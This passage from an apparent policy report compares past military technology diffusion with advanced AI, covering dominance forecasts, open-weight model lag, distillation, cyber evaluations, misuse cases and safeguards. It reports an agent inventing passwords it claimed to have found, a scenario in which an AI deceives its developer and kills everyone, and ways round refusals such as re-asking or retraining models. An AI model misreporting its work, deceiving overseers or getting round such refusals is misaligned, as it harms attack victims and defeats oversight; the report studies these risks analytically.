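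Cameron Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, in the same 2026 issue of the Texas National Security Review, shows that analysts can overestimate or underestimate weapons. It compares what Western officials and experts expected of four Russian long-range weapons with how the weapons performed in Ukraine. Before the war, many of these officials and experts thought that nobody could stop a hypersonic missile, which can manoeuvre and flies at more than five times the speed of sound. In May 2023 Ukraine shot down a hypersonic Kinzhal with a type of Patriot interceptor dating from the late 1990s. Ukraine has reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts since.

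Some analysts made the opposite mistake about the glide bomb, an old Soviet bomb fitted with a kit that adds wings and satellite guidance. They saw it as a sign that Russia was running out of better weapons. But the bomb has been very hard to stop, and Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025.

Tracy concludes that analysts should moderate their expectations and first ask how a new weapon would perform in roles that armies already need to fill. This advice is sensible and might have helped with the Islamic State, which used its quadcopters partly to correct mortar fire. But the evidence consists of four weapons belonging to one government in one war. Tracy excludes small drones because they carry small explosive charges and do a different job. Small drones best support the case against moderating expectations, and a note to the article cites their spread as a recent failure of anticipation.

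### Consumer markets

Forecasters also neglected ordinary buyers, as their misjudgements of GPS and phones showed, and so missed products cheap and simple enough for an armed group to use. O'Hanlon's difficulty with combinations of technologies made this worse, because phone companies did much of the work of combining small sensors, radios and computers, and few defence analysts studied those companies.

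Companies made the same mistake about their own customers, as McKinsey's forecast of mobile subscribers showed, so the mistake is not unique to the military. It also does not explain the errors about precision weapons, because armed groups got their guided missiles from governments.

### Adoption capacity

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues more generally that financial cost and the amount of organisational change required determine how fast a new way of fighting spreads. Each can be high or low, which gives four outcomes.

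| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | spreads fast and widely | spreads to newcomers that have no old habits to give up |
| High cost | spreads to those who can pay, mostly established powers | spreads slowly and to few |

Aircraft carriers are expensive, and a navy needs years to learn how to operate them. Horowitz uses suicide bombing as his example of a method that is cheap but requires a group to change a lot. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland never adopted it, while many younger groups did.

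The theory fits what happened well. Networked precision strike is expensive and requires an army to reorganise, and the United States had it almost to itself for two decades. GPS receivers and phones are cheap and require almost no organisational change, and they spread widely. The theory also explains why a sponsor matters so much. A government that gives a group finished missiles and some training removes most of the cost and much of the organisational burden.

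However, the theory helps forecasters only if they pick the right version of the technology. Krepinevich in 1992 and the Gillis in 2016 reasoned much as Horowitz does, but they considered systems that depend on large networks, while armed groups adopted something cheaper. A forecaster who had applied Horowitz's two tests to a $1,000 quadcopter would have immediately put it in the top left corner. Hammes did roughly that when he asked what an insurgent could do with commercial drones already on sale.

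### How far to trust the count

The scores in the table are judgements made with knowledge of the outcome, and another judge could reasonably change several. For example, RAND's drone study includes one accurate paragraph about insurgents, and *Global Trends 2025* partly described phones already in the shops. Counting all six "partly" answers about small groups as right would reduce the number of official assessments that underrated the spread from 15 to nine. Kott and Perconti reduced this problem by using several assessors, but they scored a simpler question. It is much easier to judge whether a laser-guided tank shell exists than whether a forecaster gave enough warning about militias.

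The sample is also small. Even if the 24 official assessments were a random and independent selection, the margin of error on a share of 63 percent would be

1.96 × √(0.625 × 0.375 / 24) ≈ 0.19

or 19 percentage points either way, which gives a range from 44 to 82 percent. The true uncertainty is larger. RAND produced six of the 24, some of the same people worked on several, and nobody outside government can count the classified ones.

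A further objection is that armed groups with new tools often still lost. The Islamic State lost Mosul despite its drones, and Myanmar's rebels had to give up Lashio. The Taliban won, but they relied mainly on rifles and roadside bombs. On this view, planners were right to concentrate on rival states, because small groups' new equipment rarely decided outcomes. Davis and Nacht similarly expect terrorists' gains to fall short of strategic effects.

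The objection is a strong reply to the claim that diffusion has made armed groups the equals of states. It is a weaker defence of the forecasts, because the people who commissioned them wanted to know what to buy. The Houthis did not defeat the American navy, but they ran down its stock of interceptors, and American troops near Mosul needed a defence against quadcopters even though the Islamic State was going to lose the city.

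## What current forecasts say about advanced AI

Forecasters of advanced AI disagree more widely than forecasters of drones or satellites did. Some expect one country to gain a lead that even nuclear powers could not resist. Others expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, giving rivals time to catch up. The dispute is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence, which means AI far better than people at nearly all of it.

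### From a lead in AI to dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set off the current argument in June 2024 with a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he predicted that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. Its argument has four steps:

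1. AI systems become good enough to do AI research, so progress no longer depends on the number of human researchers.
2. Better AI does better research, so a small lead grows until rivals cannot close it.
3. The leader applies its AI to weapons, hacking, robots and factories, and passes through decades of military progress in a few years.
4. It can then disarm its rivals cheaply, including those with nuclear weapons, and stop their AI programmes.

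Aschenbrenner compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. By his count the American-led coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect. If AI compresses a century of military progress into a decade, each year of lead is worth ten ordinary years:

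value of lead = speed-up × length of lead

At a tenfold speed-up, a three-year lead is equivalent to 30 years, as in the Gulf War, but a one-year lead is equivalent to only ten. Aschenbrenner also considers it plausible that a lead of a few months could be decisive, but that would require a far larger speed-up or a single capability that is enough by itself, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's forces.

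His comparison leaves out that after 1991 the United States kept its lead in those weapons for about 25 years and still lost Afghanistan to the Taliban.

Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up with the United States in AI by stealing algorithms or whole models unless American laboratories became much more secure. Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's dated predictions in a blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected Washington to tighten security, but it has loosened its export controls.

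*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet it finds better algorithms only four times as fast, because research also needs good ideas and computing power for experiments. Overall progress becomes about twice as fast, since about half of past progress came from using more chips.

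By August, OpenBrain's AI speeds up its algorithmic research 25 times. Its Chinese rival has stolen an earlier model but has half as much computing power. It manages a speed-up of 10 and is two months behind. While those rates last, the gap grows every month by

25 − 10 = 15

months of research at the ordinary pace. The Chinese company falls further behind although it is working ten times faster than it could without AI. But if a shortage of computing power held OpenBrain to a speed-up of 12, the gap would grow by only two months each month. Nobody can yet measure these multipliers, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call their fourfold figure an "uncertain best guess".

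AI 2027 concludes that the AI race will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender" by the weaker side. Neither of its two endings gives the United States as a whole a lasting advantage. In one, an AI deceives OpenBrain, the company that built it, and kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a small committee of company leaders and officials controls the AI and has power over humanity's future.

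*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They agree that automated research could give one state a "strategic monopoly", but they doubt that its rivals would let it get that far. They expect a threatened government to sabotage the leading project, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

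### Where the argument is weakest

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for AI to give a state a decisive advantage. It would have to improve military power in a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual gains, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. They assume for the sake of argument that both conditions are met and conclude that a race would then be extremely dangerous. Rivals would have a reason to attack first, the winner might lose control of its AI, and a government that kept control would have enough power over its own citizens to end democracy.

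The condition about nuclear weapons is very demanding. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear missiles, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying or intercepting each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that none gets through is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

To reach 90 percent, the attacker needs a success rate of 99.9 percent per missile, and it has to know that rate before it attacks. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines and millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers. Physics doesn't obviously rule these out, but a government that relied on them in an attack would be risking its own cities.

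Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defends the logic with a nuclear comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that if America has nuclear weapons and will use them, and Russia has none, America wins every conflict. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. As Alexander acknowledges, Washington had few bombs and did not want to use them on Moscow. A monopoly gives a government dominance only if it is willing to carry out its threats.

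The political scientist Michael Horowitz questions the idea that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview by Jordan Schneider for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he says the idea rests on three assumptions, all of which he doubts: that AGI is an endpoint one country reaches at a definite moment, that coming second is worthless, and that the attacker would know what to hit and when. Schneider adds that rivals can now follow a leading model within about three months by training on its outputs.

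If AI sped up research 25 times, a three-month lag would be equal to more than six years of ordinary progress. The two sides can therefore agree about how quickly rivals follow and still disagree about what that implies.

### Forecasts of wide diffusion

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz made the case for diffusion before large language models became famous. He compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which people build into many other things. Private companies were doing much of the innovation, for uses such as shopping and farming. If armies can use similar algorithms, military AI should spread quickly and early adopters will not stay ahead for long. But if the most useful applications come from defense laboratories, or only the richest can afford the computing power, the leaders will keep their advantage longer.

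Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task such as recognising images, and he expected these to matter most for the next two decades. General-purpose models arrived within five years. His main warning still applies because it concerns organisations. A country can invent something and then be overtaken in using it, as Britain was with the aircraft carrier. In a later interview, after working in the Pentagon under President Biden, he worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs and the US government would be slow to adopt them.

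In the same conversation he argued that "everybody essentially can now do precision", at lower cost than before. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, gave an example from Ukraine. An elite drone pilot hits the target up to 75 percent of the time and an average one 15 to 20 percent. When AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, the rate exceeds 80 percent after about half an hour of training. At those rates, hitting a target with $350 drones costs around $2,000 with an average pilot and less than $450 with AI guidance, not counting the guidance itself. Joshi had Europe's small armies in mind, but the example also applies to insurgent groups, which have even fewer trained pilots.

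The best-known statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate three processes that the dominance argument treats as one: researchers improve the methods, companies build products with them, and people and organisations change how they work. The last takes longest, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, needed decades to reorganise around electric motors. A country that leads in research therefore has no quick way to turn its lead into economic or military power.

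"AI as Normal Technology" also argues against trying to keep capable models out of the wrong hands, because such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. It recommends strengthening whatever an attacker would have to get past, such as computer networks and email filters. This approach accepts that small groups will have AI. But slow adoption by large organisations offers little reassurance about small groups, which have fewer rules to change. The Islamic State went from its first drone bombing to more than 60 a month in about half a year.

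In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Erin Dumbacher (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations groups AGI with the internet and the radio spectrum. She points out that governments have agreed to binding treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons but only loose arrangements on information technologies, and she expects arrangements for AGI to be loose too. Models could give small groups instructions for making weapons that governments once protected, though users would still have to connect the AI to equipment before it had any military effect.

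### Official strategies and sponsored studies

The language of the White House's *AI Action Plan* (July 2025) is closest to the dominance view. The plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and stricter enforcement of controls on chip exports. It also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, partly so that the rest of the world builds on American technology. These aims conflict somewhat, because a government cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The plan also addresses small groups. It asks officials to test whether frontier models, the most capable in existence, could help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it asks federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

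In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This should help with the slow adoption that worries Horowitz. But anyone with a subscription could use the same models up to a month before soldiers do, so any military advantage would have to come from secret data, better equipment or skill. *Joint Vision 2020* warned in 2000 that opponents would have much of the same commercial technology.

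China's government treats the spread of AI at home as a source of strength. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of having AI agents and smart devices in use across 70 percent of the economy and society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A national standards committee warned in the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) that AI could help people without expert knowledge make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

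RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a 2024 study for the British defence and foreign ministries, lists among the main risks that AI would give nonstate actors the means to "undermine the supremacy of state militaries". Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also of RAND, warn in *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that people without expertise may be able to develop weapons of mass destruction. Their other problems include sudden "wonder weapons" and slower shifts in national power.

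RAND's other recent work concentrates on states. Its 2025 study of the AGI race, according to RAND's own newsletter, treats the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game racing pays better whatever the other side does, so both race even though both would prefer restraint. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose a government scores mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a two-sided race at 2 and restraint alone at 1. If p is the chance that its rival holds back, then

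- restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

and restraint is better whenever p is above one half. Inspections that made each side more confident in the other could then prevent a race. In the prisoner's dilemma the scores of 4 and 3 change places, racing is always worth one point more, and trust alone does not help. Both games have two players, so neither can represent a group that downloads a finished model.

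In January 2026, Zachary Burdette and six colleagues at RAND published a study of how AI would affect four contests in future warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), they advise American forces to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which lets junior officers decide how to carry out their orders. In one of their examples, described in ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, 950 simple drones defeat a smaller number of better ones.

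The mathematics behind such results dates from the First World War. If every drone can attack any enemy drone, a force's strength is

strength = q × N²

where q is the quality of each drone and N the number. Against 950 simple drones, a force of 100 would need drones about 90 times as effective to be equal, since (950/100)² is roughly 90. If the drones fight one against one, strength grows only in proportion to N and the figure falls to 9.5. Real battles lie somewhere between. The advantage goes to whoever can buy or build in bulk, which favours China over the United States and both over any armed group. But a rebel force attacking an isolated garrison may be the side with more drones.

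In his RAND essay *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson comes closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, arguing that resilience and risk management should be central to any competitive AI strategy.

### OpenAI's interviews with security officials

In February 2026 OpenAI published *AI and International Security*, a study by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues of why informed people disagree so much. They interviewed senior figures in national security, science and economics, many of whom had held high office, and thank 18 of them by name. The interviewees include Horowitz; H. R. McMaster, who doubted in 2003 that information technology would reveal the whole battlefield; Richard Danzig, who studied Aum Shinrikyo's failures; RAND's president, Jason Matheny; and OpenAI's own chief economist. Because this group overlaps with the people who write other forecasts, its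 agreement with them is weak evidence.

None of them was confident they could predict the future. The retired general Jack Shanahan complained that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Danzig thought AI's military effect would depend mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it.

Pruet and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes down to how AI capability grows with computing power. If capability improves gradually as a country adds computing power, a weaker rival loses little by waiting and has no strong reason to attack. If capability jumps at some threshold, the first country past it may gain a decisive advantage, so the rival has a reason to strike before then. They also describe a third possibility, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a few areas such as hacking.

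The cost of reaching a threshold also determines who can reach it. If the most dangerous capabilities require far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China will have them, and other countries may become militarily irrelevant. If the cost is very low, small groups might develop destabilising military capabilities. Pruet and colleagues do not choose between these outcomes. The future of lasers, supercomputers and hypersonic missiles is also uncertain, they write, but people do not argue about whether those technologies will let small groups undermine states.

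That contrast depends on the examples. Lasers and hypersonic missiles are expensive military machines, and in 2014 experts were equally sure that armed drones would not help terrorists much. Forecasters are probably more uncertain about AI, but part of the difference is that they now ask about small groups at all.

The paper gives individuals and nonstate actors limited attention. It lists 12 technical uncertainties, including how far AI will reduce the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Pruet and colleagues chose three others for closer study: whether AI will speed up military science, how differences in computing power between nations affect their strength, and how long secrets will last. They also propose two new measures, the AI output a country can sustain and the time it needs to redirect its computers in an emergency. Governments could use both to compare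 themselves with one another, but neither would show how few resources a group of ten people would need to do something dangerous. OpenAI sells AI to governments and the public, which gives it an interest in being thought essential to national security, but admitting this much ignorance does little to promote its products.

### Small groups in the forecasts

| Forecast | Advantage to the leader | How long it lasts | What small groups get |
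|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | decisive, even over nuclear powers | long enough to set the rules for everyone | cheap weapons of mass destruction, if models or designs leak |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | decisive | indefinitely, if people keep control of the AI | older open-weight models, and a catastrophic weapon only if they obtain a newer one |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | decisive if rivals allow it | rivals sabotage the leader first | expert help with hacking and biological weapons |
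| Horowitz (2018) | depends on how well armies adopt AI | short if commercial technology matters most | little discussion, since he compares armed forces |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | limited by slow adoption | rivals have time to follow | capable models, which defenders should plan for |
| RAND on the AGI race | possibly large | uncertain | no place in a two-player game |
| Pruet and colleagues | unsettled | unsettled | anything from little to the power to undermine states |

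Current forecasts still overlook small actors, mainly when they compare countries. Katzke and Futerman reasonably assume that only well-resourced states could build the first superintelligence, but they say much less about who might use a copy. A 2026 chapter by RAND researchers, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, discusses national competitiveness in terms of governance, talent, data and computing power. Armed groups have little of any of these, but they need very little to use a finished model that someone else built. In *From Data to Victory*, an article in an American military journal, Grossman and Goldman (2026) observe that AI technologies "are diffusing widely" but frame the contest as a race for analytic superiority, much as the Joint Chiefs wrote about information superiority in 1996.

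Hendrycks and colleagues give the fullest treatment of terrorists and other rogue actors. They want governments to track advanced chips as they track uranium, protect models from theft, and make companies build in safeguards against misuse. In *AI 2027* the safeguards work, because the dangerous model runs only on the company's servers and resists attempts to trick it. American officials in the story believe that terrorists with a copy might be able to destroy civilisation. China steals a model but no terrorist does, so the scenario includes the danger of diffusion but assumes that models spread only to one rival state.

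Nearly all the forecasts that discuss small groups focus on weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. These cases deserve the most worry because one success could kill a great many people. But small groups have mostly used new technology for more ordinary purposes, such as aiming mortars, planning routes, recruiting and filming their attacks. Current forecasts contain much less about a militia using AI to translate intercepted calls or guide a $350 drone, which requires neither rare skill nor a leading model.

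Some studies treat the extent of diffusion as an open question. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, lays out five scenarios based on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. It presents open-weight models as a protection against concentrated power that also requires stronger defences against misuse.

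The leading AI developers are nonstate actors by this report's definition. The United States government built GPS and the first stealth aircraft, or paid contractors to build them, and decided who could use them. Private companies own the most capable AI models, and governments are among their customers. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to take over the leading laboratories, which would give the government control of the American lead in AI. Until that happens, a forecast that "the United States" will have a decisive advantage leaves open whether the president or a company's chief executive would control it.

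## How well the pattern fits advanced AI

A chief executive can decide who uses the company's best model but can't control when a rival will offer one nearly as good. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows how quickly AI abilities have spread beyond the leading companies and what those companies have kept to themselves.

### How far the free models lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a useful measure of diffusion is the lag between a leading closed model and the first open-weight model that performs as well. Epoch AI, a research group, measures this lag with a score that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its estimate of about three months in October 2025. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models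 overall, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. By comparison, the United States had long-range precision strike almost to itself for about 25 years.

The lag in hacking skill is longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models on short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on taking over simulated company networks, which requires many steps. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on the short tasks and a leading model of November 2025 on the networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026,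 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of the next version, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

The largest open models need a server, which a small group would have to rent. Epoch AI found that in 2025, models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, a person with a good gaming computer can privately run a model comparable to the best one from a year ago.

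### Copying a model from its answers

One reason for the short lag is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one:

1. The copier opens accounts with the company that hosts the stronger model, called the teacher, and sends it a large number of questions.
2. It saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher displays.
3. It trains its own model, the student, to give the same answers.

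Guarding a model's weights against theft doesn't prevent distillation, because the copier doesn't need them. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation is eroding the lead that American military AI depends on. On one public leaderboard, the gap between the top American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026.

Elbaum also cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers spent $600 to get abilities similar to those of Meta's Llama, which had cost $82,000 to train. This comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the Stanford team started with Llama itself and spent the $600 teaching it to follow instructions by imitating an OpenAI model. Anyone copying a model this way still needs a good model to start from, although they can now download one.

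Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, was far behind the leading American models at writing software exploits, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why. That would make sense if the American models refuse most hacking requests, because a model distilled from them would have few examples of exploits to learn from.

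### What a falling price would mean

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six of its releases. Firefox's developers publish these fixes before the corrected version reaches users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce, which most criminal gangs could afford.

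Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a task costs C₀ today, its cost after t years would be

C = C₀ / 13ᵗ

A task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the slower rate, the $1,000 task would cost $200 after one year and $40 after two. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, and cautioned that the steepest declines were recent and might not last.

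There are also reasons to think that real tasks will not follow the benchmark trend:

- A benchmark measures only the model's part of a job. A criminal with a Firefox attack still has to lure victims to a web page, avoid the police and turn the access into money. Suppose that $600 of a $1,000 job pays for the model and $400 for everything else. At a 13-fold annual fall, the job would cost $446 after a year and $404 after two, and it could never cost less than $400.
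- The price falls for a fixed level of ability, but defenders make targets harder. An attack on next year's browser may need next year's best model, and *The Price of Progress* finds that running frontier models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive.
- Benchmarks have clear questions and answers that are easy to check. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None of them met the standard it expects of an employee.

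A low price also helps little if the model fails at the task. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek did not get nearly as far.

### Who has misused AI

Criminals were early users. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one hacker had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to help write the ransom demands. That November the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same agent against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. The agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though it made up some of the passwords it claimed to have found.

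Lone attackers have used chatbots to plan bombings. On New Year's Day 2025 an American soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a car outside a Las Vegas hotel. He died and seven people were injured. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Both men could have found similar information with a search engine, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots helped.

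Governments use AI for propaganda. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments seemed to attract little attention.

These cases come mostly from companies and police forces that could read the users' conversations. Nobody can read the conversations of a gang that runs an open-weight model on its own server, so the public record probably understates misuse of downloaded models.

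Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break down the expected harm from terrorism as

harm = attempts × success rate × severity

AI seems likely to raise both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed, because a lone attacker can get advice that adapts to the situation without telling an accomplice. Its effect on severity is less certain, because the attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out the attack. If AI raised attempts by 20 percent and the success rate by 50 percent, with no change in severity, expected harm would rise by 80 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either increase.

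Kempkey and colleagues also found that human skill is what has moved between war zones so far. Mexican cartels' drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, before capable chatbots existed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) similarly expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier and to strengthen counterterrorism, but not to transform terrorism overnight.

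Misuse of AI so far fits the pattern seen with phones and satellite pictures. It does not yet support forecasts of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, but a few years without such an attack are weak evidence about the risk from much more capable models.

### What the leading companies keep

Small groups can run advanced models but cannot train them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even large companies outside the United States have much less computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's, the world's largest.

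A militia depends on whoever publishes a model's weights, much as Hezbollah depends on Iran for missiles. But Iran has to replace the missiles Hezbollah fires, whereas a company supplies a model once. If Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing weights, small groups would fall behind the frontier but keep the models they already had.

The leading companies also hold back some of their strongest systems. The lag figures compare models that outsiders can test, so they understate how far open models trail the best models in existence. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, a four-month lag between public releases means an actual lag of seven months.

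Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was a test of how well withholding a model works. On 7 April 2026 the company announced the model but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to take over "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that AISI had built. It completed the 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, so it was much easier to attack than a well-run company's.

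Similar abilities became available in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, which solves the network in 3 of 10 attempts | selected organisations |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which also solves it in 3 of 10 | paying customers, with safeguards |
| by 23 July | testers have seen four public closed models solve it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts | paying customers, with safeguards |
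| after July's tests | Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3, which solves it in 1 of 10 | anyone with a large enough server |

Another company's public model matched the restricted one after 16 days. But AISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer could not easily have got the same help. For someone who wanted to attack a network without supervision, the ability stayed scarce for about four months.

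Kimi K3's result was weak. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, reported that the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But an attacker can try again. At a true rate of 10 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

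In a real network, each failure might also alert somebody.

The more advanced skill stayed scarce for longer. CAISI gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. By the end of October, GLM-5.3 was writing working attacks on Firefox. The tests are too different to compare directly, but together they suggest that Anthropic's restriction was one of several things that gave defenders four to seven months. Safeguards on the public models and the open models' lag accounted for much of that time.

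By then, the most advanced models had improved again. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the model took over a much harder network in all 12 of its runs. The network had no planted weakness, and its designers had reviewed its security, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI again switched off the model's safeguards. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one will be able to do the same by mid-2027.

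### Controls on signals, servers and files

A hosted AI model is in some ways easier to control than GPS was. The Pentagon could withhold the precise signal but could not know who was using the open one. A company that hosts a model can read requests, refuse them and close accounts, but if it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run.

| | Precise GPS signal | Hosted AI model | Downloaded weights |
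|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier see who is using it? | no, because receivers only listen | yes | no |
| Can the supplier refuse a user? | yes, by withholding the key | yes, by closing the account | no |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | yes | yes | no |
| Common way round the control | correcting the open signal | false accounts, disguised requests, distillation | retraining the model to stop refusing |

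Safeguards on hosted models are improving but can still be bypassed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick independently had an 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's main advantage is that it can notice the failed attempts. It monitors accounts it considers risky more closely and refuses them a wider range of requests.

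With downloaded weights, nobody notices. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers simply asked again until it complied.

Before publishing a model, a developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked for open-weight protein models without spoiling their other uses, but that further training by a user might undo it. AISI considers several partial measures more useful together than any one alone.

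Governments have focused on the models that are easiest to control. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking capabilities of certain closed models, but the scheme reportedly does not cover open ones. Washington had a similar problem with satellite images because it could restrict American companies but not their foreign competitors.

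### A lead that might compound

Aschenbrenner expects AI to design its own successors, which drones and GPS receivers do not do. If he is right, the record of earlier technologies will be a poor guide to AI, because someone could gain a decisive advantage before the technology spreads.

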